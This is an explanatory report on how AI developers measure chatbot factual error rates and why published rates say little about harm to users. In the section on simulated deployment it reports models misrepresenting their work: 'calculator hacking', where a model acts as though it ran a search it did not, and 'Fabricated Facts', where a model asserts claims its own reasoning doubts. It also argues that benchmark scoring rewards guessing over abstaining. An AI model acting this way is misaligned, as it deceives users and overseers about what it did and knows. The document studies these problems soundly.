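# Whether AI developers track harm from wrong answers, and what publishing error rates achieves

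## What are a factual error, an error rate and a harm?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers are false. The companies that make them say so openly, and some publish figures for how often it happens. These figures don't measure what happens to the people who read the answers. A false answer leads to injury or financial loss only if several other things happen first, and any of them may not.

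A parent might ask ChatGPT how much paracetamol a four-year-old can have in a day. ChatGPT replies with a figure in milligrams and an explanation, and a short notice nearby says that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The same notice would appear with a pasta recipe. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* adds that the model can sound confident when it is wrong and may invent quotations and studies, and it advises users to check important information against reliable sources. Even with these warnings, the parent still has to decide whether to give the dose.

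If the figure is wrong, the answer contains a factual error, meaning a statement that is false when the model gives it. Outdated recommendations therefore count as errors, and a model can give them because it learns from text that stops at a cutoff date. Omissions don't count, so an answer can lack the warning the parent needed and still contain no factual error. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) describes a Yale School of Medicine study in which AI-written clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long symptoms had lasted.

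Developers more often speak of hallucination, by which they usually mean a false or invented statement presented as fact. The exact meaning varies, even within one company. OpenAI's help page applies the word to any response that is not factually accurate. OpenAI's research announcement *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds the condition that the model states the error confidently. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a "hallucination rate" that covers every claim with a minor or major error, whether or not it was stated confidently. Researchers' definitions vary too. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as confident incorrectness. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) attributes the problem to too many definitions, each covering a different aspect of hallucination.

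*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers use "hallucination" only for output that has no basis in the training data or the prompt. By that definition, a model that faithfully repeats an outdated dose from its training data has not hallucinated, even though a child given that dose still gets the wrong amount. Factual error is therefore a better unit than hallucination for tracing the consequences of an answer.

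### Counting errors

The claim-level error rate is the share of separate factual claims that are wrong, and the response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error, or at least one major error. The grader is the person or model that judges the claims. OpenAI used another language model with access to the web, and human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims. It graded answers to prompts representative of production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a deployed product.

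The results appear in OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For GPT-4o, an older model, 12.9% of claims were wrong and 20.6% of responses had at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family of August 2025, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. One kind of rate can't be calculated from the other. GPT-4o's responses averaged 6.8 correct claims and therefore roughly one wrong claim, yet about four in five had no major error. Many of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in the same responses. The share of responses with a major error is the figure relevant to harm, because people act on answers.

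These numbers come from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known faults. Anthropic also publishes system cards, and its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) summarises their information on capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards.

### Why the false answers read so well

A chatbot's language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text that isn't labelled true or false. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that the model therefore produces plausible continuations rather than looking up verified facts. It can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't follow one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates,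 all in the right format but wrong.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on how often a language model generates errors. Any model that generates text can also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, and the rate at which it generates errors is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. Where there is no pattern to learn, the model classifies badly, so it must also generate many errors. For arbitrary facts, the bound is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should state false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and it applies to a model before the later training that reduces hallucination. It therefore explains where false statements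 come from, but not how many remain in a product.

Some factual errors persist, according to the same account, because of how developers score models. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model can instead abstain, which means declining to give a specific answer because it does not know. OpenAI compared two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A newer model can also abstain less than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos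 5 on factual questions without reference material, and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

For the child to come to harm, ChatGPT has to give an answer, the answer has to be wrong in a way that matters, the parent has to believe it and act on it, and the dose has to do damage. The parent may instead notice that the figure disagrees with the label on the bottle, or the child's fever may pass before anyone opens it. Over many users, the steps multiply:

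serious losses = answers given × share with a major error × share of those acted on × share of those causing serious loss

Each share applies only to what is left from the step before. The numbers below are inventions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Step | Invented share | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gives an answer | | 100,000,000 |
| The answer has a major error | 5% | 5,000,000 |
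| The user believes it and acts on it | 10% | 500,000 |
| A serious loss follows | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |

The 10% combines belief and action. For example, half of the users who receive a wrong answer could believe it, and a fifth of those who believe it could act on it.

A published response-level error rate supplies only the 5%. Cutting that rate tenfold would reduce serious losses from 500 to 50, but so would users acting on 1% of the wrong answers instead of 10%. Losses would rise to 5,000 if a serious loss followed 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If those two shares are known only to within a factor of ten in either direction, the same 5% error rate is compatible with anywhere from 5 to 50,000 serious losses.

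The factors may also be related. People who trust a tool more are less likely to catch its mistakes, and Axios raises the possibility that people will stop checking AI altogether if it is accurate often enough. That is conjecture, but if the error rate halved to 2.5% and the share of wrong answers that people act on doubled to 20%, there would still be 500 losses.

A single average can also mislead by hiding which errors cause harm. Suppose 1 million of the 100 million answers concern medicines, and all 500 serious losses come from the 50,000 wrong answers among them. If the developer halves the error rate on every other subject, the overall rate drops from 5% to about 2.5%. That would look impressive in a system card, but 500 people would still suffer a serious loss. A count of errors can't measure harm because some errors are much more harmful than others. Kalai and colleagues, for example,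 contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false figure for how much weight an elevator can carry.

*Name it to tame it*, a set of definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists several kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Some harms, such as financial loss, are easier to quantify than others, such as damage to a reputation. A wrong answer can also harm someone who never saw it, as it would the four-year-old.

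From here on, an incident means a recorded event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Definitions vary. If the parent notices the mistake before giving the medicine, the OECD would call the event a "hazard", its term for something that could plausibly lead to an incident, because it reserves "incident" for actual harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that there was still no consensus definition in July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not adjudicate every factual claim in them. Any count of incidents therefore depends on which definition its compilers use. It depends even more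 on whether someone connected the harm to the chatbot, which a doctor treating a sick child may have no reason to do.

### Four things a developer can disclose

The least a developer can offer is a general disclosure, a warning that gives no rate, subject or severity. ChatGPT has carried one since it was a free research preview. *Appendix 2*, a set of screenshots of ChatGPT disclaimers, shows that the opening screen at that time warned users that the system might occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information and was "not intended to give advice". In terms of the product above, the parent learns from such a warning only that the error rate is greater than zero.

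A benchmark score is more precise, but it often measures something other than an error rate. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the model scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test built around the ways clinicians use chatbots. Answers earn points for meeting the criteria in a rubric, and OpenAI then adjusts the total for the length of the answers. So a score of 64.7 does not mean that 35 answers in 100 were wrong, and it is little evidence of how well the model answers a worried parent.

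An error rate from real use comes closer, because it is based on questions people actually ask. The GPT-5 figures are roughly of this kind, since OpenAI chose prompts to resemble production traffic. The conversations sampled also have to be representative. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and it cautions that error rates on this set should be much higher than the true rates in production.

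The last possibility is a record of harm, which would state how many people suffered a loss, how serious it was, which product was involved and over what period. The AI Incident Database is an attempt by outsiders to keep such a record. If a developer kept its own and counted 500 serious losses in 100 million answers, anyone could calculate the rate of harm without knowing what share of the answers were wrong or what share of the wrong answers led to a loss. But the total would not show which of those shares to reduce.

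An error rate or a harm count is a specific disclosure when the developer ties it to a stated product, use and period. OpenAI's GPT-5 figures meet that standard only in part. They are for a stated product, but a single percentage covers questions about medicine doses and everything else people ask. Does any developer trace its wrong answers to the losses they cause? And does a general warning or a published error rate give enough information to act on, either to a parent deciding on a dose or to a regulator responsible for a whole population?

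## How do developers measure how often their models are wrong?

To measure how often a model is wrong, a developer has to choose the questions, decide what counts as wrong, and pick a person or program to mark the answers. Each choice affects the result, so the same model can have two very different error rates that are both correct. GPT-4o got 61% of questions wrong on one OpenAI test, while 12.9% of its claims were wrong on another.

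The 61% comes from SimpleQA, where the questions are obscure but the answers are short and easy to mark, while the 12.9% comes from prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where answers are long and hard to mark. Usually, the closer developers' questions are to real use, the less certain it is that the answers have been marked correctly.

### Short questions with one right answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Human annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A ChatGPT grader compares each of a model's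 answers with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong claim makes an answer incorrect even if the model hedges, as when it names the right footballer but adds that it thinks another man scored too, but isn't sure.

Marking of this kind is reliable. The team read 300 marked answers and disagreed with the grader on two. The reference answers are slightly less reliable. After a third annotator attempted 1,000 of the questions, the team estimated that about 3% were faulty, often because the wording was ambiguous or reputable sources disagreed. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google later produced a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions by removing duplicates and dealing with wrong labels and uneven topic coverage.

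The choice of questions is the bigger limit. Annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, so SimpleQA is deliberately hard and its error rates are much higher than a typical user would see. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. A parent's question about a child's fever would be unlikely to qualify, because medical advice changes and the right answer depends on the child. OpenAI's published SimpleQA results for GPT-5 also come from models without web access, whereas ChatGPT can browse by default.

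Accuracy in short answers doesn't guarantee accuracy in long ones. Wei and colleagues left this question open, and *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested it by asking 16 models the same factual questions twice, once alone and once inside a longer request. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, then get it wrong in an account of his life. One wrong answer also made the next more likely.

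SimpleQA is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions, especially for seeing whether they abstain or guess, but it can't measure how often ChatGPT misleads people.

### One test, three error rates

Even after deciding how to mark answers, a developer can calculate very different error rates from the same results. It can divide the number of wrong answers by all the questions, by the questions the model attempted, or by the questions it failed to answer correctly. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%, so the three methods give error rates of about 75%, 76% and 99%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%, which gives about 26%, 54% and 33%.

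| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% |
| Questions attempted | 75 ÷ 99 = 76% | 26 ÷ 48 = 54% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 75 ÷ 76 = 99% | 26 ÷ 78 = 33% |

A user who already has an answer needs to know how often the model is wrong when it attempts a question. By that measure, the newer model was still wrong more than half the time, because much of its improvement came from answering less often. OpenAI reports wrong answers as a share of all questions and calls this the "hallucination rate". In the same part of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also uses that term for the share of claims in ChatGPT's answers that are wrong.

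Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, divides by the questions not answered correctly. Its benchmark, AA-Omniscience, began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that an automated agent drew the questions from authoritative sources and that they aimed for ones only an expert could answer. The model has no web access, and its instructions tell it that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the resulting scores are:

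index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

A news article, *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 85.53%. That does not mean 86% of its answers were wrong. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had an index of 20, so its wrong answers came to 57 − 20 = 37% of all questions. Those 37 make up 86% of the 43 in every 100 that it failed to get right. (The article gives the hallucination rate for a slightly lower reasoning setting than the other two scores, but the arithmetic agrees.)

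The newest results come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These scores imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of about 57%. The table also includes three models tested on the earlier version, for comparison. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, the shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from their published index and hallucination rate.

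| Model | Right | Wrong | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 36% |

Fable 5.2 gave the fewest wrong answers in the table, on the harder set of questions, yet its hallucination rate is higher than those of two models that were wrong far more often. This is because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it abstained on. Suppose a model answers 30 questions in 100 correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 30 ÷ 70, or 43%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, it still gives 30 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 30 ÷ 40, or 75%.

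The lowest hallucination rates on the new version are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a small model. A rate of 4% means that the model gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions, but the answers it did give could still be unreliable. A model that got 1 question in 100 right and 4 wrong, and abstained on the other 95, would also score about 4%, although 80% of its answers were wrong. A model that abstained on every question would score 0%. A low rate may also be easier for a small model to reach. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori, on which a model that has learned no Māori can simply abstain, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

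People who quote error rates often leave out the denominator. The summary of Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, gives hallucination rates of 22% to 94% across 26 leading models without stating what the percentages are shares of. A reader could easily conclude that one of the models is wrong 94% of the time.

### Why a score can reward guessing

AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Most tests don't, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing, because a model that always guesses will rank above one that has the same knowledge but admits when it doesn't know the answer.

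The same researchers found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower under its rubric than a reasonable answer containing a hallucination. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when a search fails to find the answer.

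Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for every question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, it can expect this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The result is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

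The penalty in AA-Omniscience corresponds to a target of 0.5, which is lax for a question about a medicine dose. If Artificial Analysis took off nine points for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2's 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones would give it a score of 79 − 108 = −29, though the model might abstain more often if its instructions mentioned the penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm from a wrong answer, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. Any target is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but graders can still mark a model fairly if its instructions state the target.

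They also want the penalty in the mainstream tests, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience is now one of the nine tests in the company's main index, so a developer who wants a high ranking has some reason to discourage guessing.

The argument is convincing about what a model should do to maximise its score. It doesn't establish how many of today's errors come from scoring and how many from gaps in what models have learned. The difference between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini fits the theory, but OpenAI changed more than the scoring between those two models.

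### Checking an answer claim by claim

An answer about giving medicine to a feverish child might contain separate claims about the amount per dose, the time between doses and the daily maximum, and any of them could be wrong. There is no one-line reference answer to grade it against, so OpenAI checks the claims one at a time.

The GPT-5 system card describes how OpenAI measured factual errors on two public sets of prompts: LongFact, for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, and FActScore, for biographies. OpenAI's o3 model lists the factual claims in each answer that are relevant to the prompt. OpenAI gives these claims, in batches of ten, to another copy of o3, along with the original prompt and answer. That copy searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without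 browsing. Since o3 was also one of the models tested, it graded its own answers and may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make.

For the prompts that resemble production traffic, OpenAI published results for four models, all with browsing switched on:

| Model | Claims wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
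| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking look like two versions of the same finding, but the likeness is a coincidence. If 7.2 correct claims are 95.5% of the total, an average response contains about 7.5 claims. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, the share of responses with at least one error would be:

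1 − 0.955^7.5 ≈ 29%

Only 4.8% of responses had a major error. Part of the gap must arise because the 4.8% excludes responses with only minor errors. The rest may arise because errors cluster in a few responses, leaving more of the others without any.

A hundred responses contain about 750 claims, of which about 34 are wrong. If all 34 were major, they would have to fit into about five responses, with seven wrong claims in each. Almost everything in those responses would be false, so clustering alone probably doesn't explain the 4.8%. If errors didn't cluster at all, about one wrong claim in seven would have to be major to produce that figure. The truth is probably in between, since Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that errors came in runs. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of responses that contain any error.

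The choice of measure also affects how much progress a developer can report. The share of wrong claims fell by 65% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, while the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%. The second figure is closer to what users care about, but it depends on which errors the grader classes as major. The grader has only the conversation to go on, so it can't account for a small dosage error mattering more for one child than for another. Kalai and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a response about mobiles in which every claim might be true.

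Checking the claims in answers to realistic prompts comes closest of these methods to measuring an error rate for real use. But the figures are for ChatGPT with browsing on, and OpenAI notes that many requests from software that calls its models directly don't use browsing.

### Conversations that users flagged

Developers can also use errors that users report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations that users of earlier models had reported as containing factual errors. OpenAI removed identifying details, had newer models answer again, and measured how often the new answers contained any error and how often they repeated the reported one. The largest GPT-5.6 model made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often.

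This is a good way to check whether a developer has fixed known faults in subjects that real people ask about. But the error rate on these conversations is weak evidence of how often the model errs in everyday use, since OpenAI chose them because they contained errors.

The set also leaves out any error that no user noticed, which makes it less useful for tracing harm. A parent who reports a wrong dose may well have spotted it before giving the medicine, whereas a parent who believes the dose has no reason to report anything. Users with expert knowledge can flag mistakes that others would miss, so the set probably over-represents subjects that experts ask about.

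A test built from an old model's errors can also make a new model look more accurate than the old one when it isn't. If each model gives wrong answers to a random 5% of prompts, all of the old model's original answers in the test will be wrong, but the new model will get about 95% of the prompts right. Running the old model again on the same prompts removes much of this effect, but the test may still favour a model whose weaknesses differ from those of the models that users complained about.

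### Replaying real conversations

A developer can estimate how a model will behave in use by testing it on past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. Graders with fixed instructions then count each known kind, and OpenAI uses the counts to forecast how often each will occur in use. After release, the same graders review real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can compare the forecast with what happened.

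OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered only users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others. The median forecast of how often a behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been forecast as 15 or just under 7. Some forecasts were much less accurate. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21.

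For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also compared with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. It did better where behaviour had changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of those.

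None of the 20 categories measures ordinary factual errors. The nearest, "Fabricated Facts", covers only statements that the model presents as true although its own written reasoning indicates that they are not. A wrong dose would not count if the reasoning showed no sign that the model doubted it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies in this category, and the graders later found 322, or about 0.3% of replies. That rate is not comparable to the 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking responses with a major error, because the reasoning behind most false statements probably doesn't indicate that they are false. OpenAI has also said that its grader for this category has relatively low precision, meaning that many of the cases it flags are not real ones.

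The limitation is OpenAI's choice of what to count. The company says the technique could apply to any property of a model in use, so it could replay the same conversations and pass the replies to the web-connected grader from the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI could then forecast factual errors before release and check the forecast afterwards. Outsiders could attempt a rougher version with public data. When the team used WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the forecasts' average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but they were still somewhat informative.

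The check after release matters because a rate measured at launch may not hold two months later, even if the model stays the same. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than it did between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of that. Practical problems can also prevent a useful check. By the time GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates.

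The method stops after a single reply, so it can't show whether the user believed the answer or acted on it. A close match between the forecast and the later count also doesn't show that the graders are right, because the same graders produce both.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

A grader can go wrong by passing a false claim or by flagging a true one. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims that it passes. The flagged claims are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

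observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same derivation to AI graders:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

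Suppose a grader flags 90% of false claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of true ones (its specificity). If it flags 8% of all claims, the true error rate is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. In a batch of 1,000 claims, about 35 are false, and the grader catches 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 965 true claims, or about 48. If a developer published 8% as its error rate, most of the claims counted as errors would be true.

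Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the bias depends on how good the model is. With the grader above, the raw figure is too low when more than a third of claims are false and too high when fewer are. As models improve, false alarms make up a growing part of the published error rate. The corrected figure also becomes very sensitive to the grader's specificity, as it does here with an observed rate of 8% and a sensitivity of 0.90:

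| Specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 0.98 | 6.8% |
| 1.00 | 8.9% |

To find the specificity, people have to check a large sample of claims themselves. If they estimated the 0.95 from 200 true claims, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate would run from about 0.1% to 7%, even with no other source of uncertainty. With 2,000 true claims, it would run from about 2.4% to 4.6%. Lee and colleagues note that evaluations with AI graders typically lack such an interval.

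OpenAI's grader agreed with human checkers 75% of the time, but that figure doesn't supply the missing numbers because it combines both kinds of mistake. It also probably doesn't describe an ordinary sample of claims. The grader flagged only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, so if people had disagreed with it on 25% of a random sample, at least 20% of the sample must have been claims that the grader passed and people rejected. But OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people did. The sample more likely contained an unusually high number of disputed claims, or came from less accurate models.

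The grader flagged 4.5% of claims, so its false alarms can't have exceeded that share, and its specificity on this traffic must have been at least about 0.955. That still allows a wide range of true error rates. The true rate would be 1.7% if specificity were 0.97 and sensitivity 0.90, but 5.9% if specificity were 0.99 and sensitivity 0.60.

A more basic problem is that the correction treats human judgement as the truth. If OpenAI is right that its grader finds errors people miss, comparing the grader with people will make it look less accurate than it is. To calculate a trustworthy correction, a developer would first need better human checkers, perhaps specialists with time to consult sources.

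Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, since a grader that is equally inaccurate on two models may still rank them correctly, though it can get the size of the gap wrong. If OpenAI's grader had a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.90 for both o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the 65% fall in wrong claims would really be about 77%, because false alarms make up more of the newer model's total. The grader may also be more accurate on one model than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying the same correction to both models can then bias the comparison, and that the bias can become severe when the grader is weak.

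These problems are worst for rare errors, which include many of the most dangerous. OpenAI says its deployment simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at rates well above that limit, false alarms far outnumber the real cases. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake about a medicine, and a developer checks 100,000 answers with a grader far better than the one in the example above, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.999. The grader will flag nine of the ten dangerous answers, along with about 100 harmless ones. Pharmacists could read all 109 and pick out the nine, but to find the tenth they would have to read the other 99,891.

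## Which error rates do developers publish?

In early 2026 OpenAI stopped including its most useful error rates in its system cards. These measured how often its models were wrong on prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use. From April it relied mainly on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, which are a much harder test. Readers can use the newer figures to tell whether one model makes fewer mistakes than another, but not to estimate how many wrong answers people receive.

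### How OpenAI's reporting changed

OpenAI still used the older approach in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied GPT-5.2 in December. A grader with web access checked answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reported the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error, and concluded that GPT-5.2 Thinking performed on par with or slightly better than its predecessors.

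The overall percentages appear only in charts. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, they were 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's original figures for GPT-5 Thinking, from August 2025, were 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine's numbers are right, the share of the same model's claims that were wrong fell by about three quarters in four months, while the share of its responses with a major error rose by about half. This suggests that OpenAI had changed the prompts, the grader or the version of the model it tested.

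By March, OpenAI's system cards no longer included the production rates. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published three days later, have no section on hallucination. OpenAI was still measuring factual errors, though. eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* describes internal tests covering medicine, law and finance. In these tests, the new model's hallucination rate was 26.8% lower than before with web search and 19.7% lower without it. On conversations that users had flagged, the rate was 22.5% lower with web search and 9.6% lower without it.

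OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, again has a hallucination section, but the section's only test uses flagged conversations. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) added two sets of prompts. One represents "factuality-heavy" ChatGPT conversations, and the other, called "high stakes", contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, uses the same three sets.

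| Release | Prompts | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative of real conversations | Wrong claims; responses with a major error |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | High-stakes; user-flagged | Change from earlier models, outside the system card |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March | None in the system card | No factual error rate |
| GPT-5.5, April | User-flagged | Wrong claims; responses with any error |
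| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | Factuality-heavy; user-flagged; high-stakes | Wrong claims; responses with any error |
| GPT-5.6, July | User-flagged | Responses with any error; reported errors repeated |
| GPT-5.6 update, August | Factuality-heavy; user-flagged; high-stakes | Wrong claims; responses with any error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | User-flagged | Responses with any error; reported errors repeated |

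OpenAI changed the response-level measure as well as the prompts. In December it counted a response as wrong only if it had a major error, but in the later cards any error is enough. The two sets of response-level rates wouldn't be directly comparable even if the prompts had stayed the same.

OpenAI had not reversed the change by October. In *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update OpenAI published that month, the only heading under "Hallucinations" is still for performance on flagged conversations. Factuality has also become less prominent in OpenAI's announcements. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September, has a section on factuality, but *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* doesn't.

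The figures for factuality-heavy conversations come closest to a production rate among the newer figures. They might even be more useful than a production rate for tracing harm, because an average over all ChatGPT traffic includes poems and role play, where false statements rarely hurt anyone. If OpenAI also published the share of traffic that is factuality-heavy, readers could calculate a minimum overall error rate. For example, if 20% of all responses came from such conversations and 10% of those responses contained an error, at least 2% of all responses would contain one.

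That calculation works only if the sample is typical of factual conversations. OpenAI describes the prompts as representative, but it also says it chose all three sets to show where the model is most likely to hallucinate. It warns that none of the results reflects how common errors are in production.

### Why claims improved more than responses

OpenAI found that, in flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

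Taken literally, a 23% rise in the share of correct claims is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a higher starting share would end up above 100%. OpenAI may have meant that claims were 23% less likely to be wrong. Under either reading, if responses also contain more claims, the share of responses with an error may fall only slightly.

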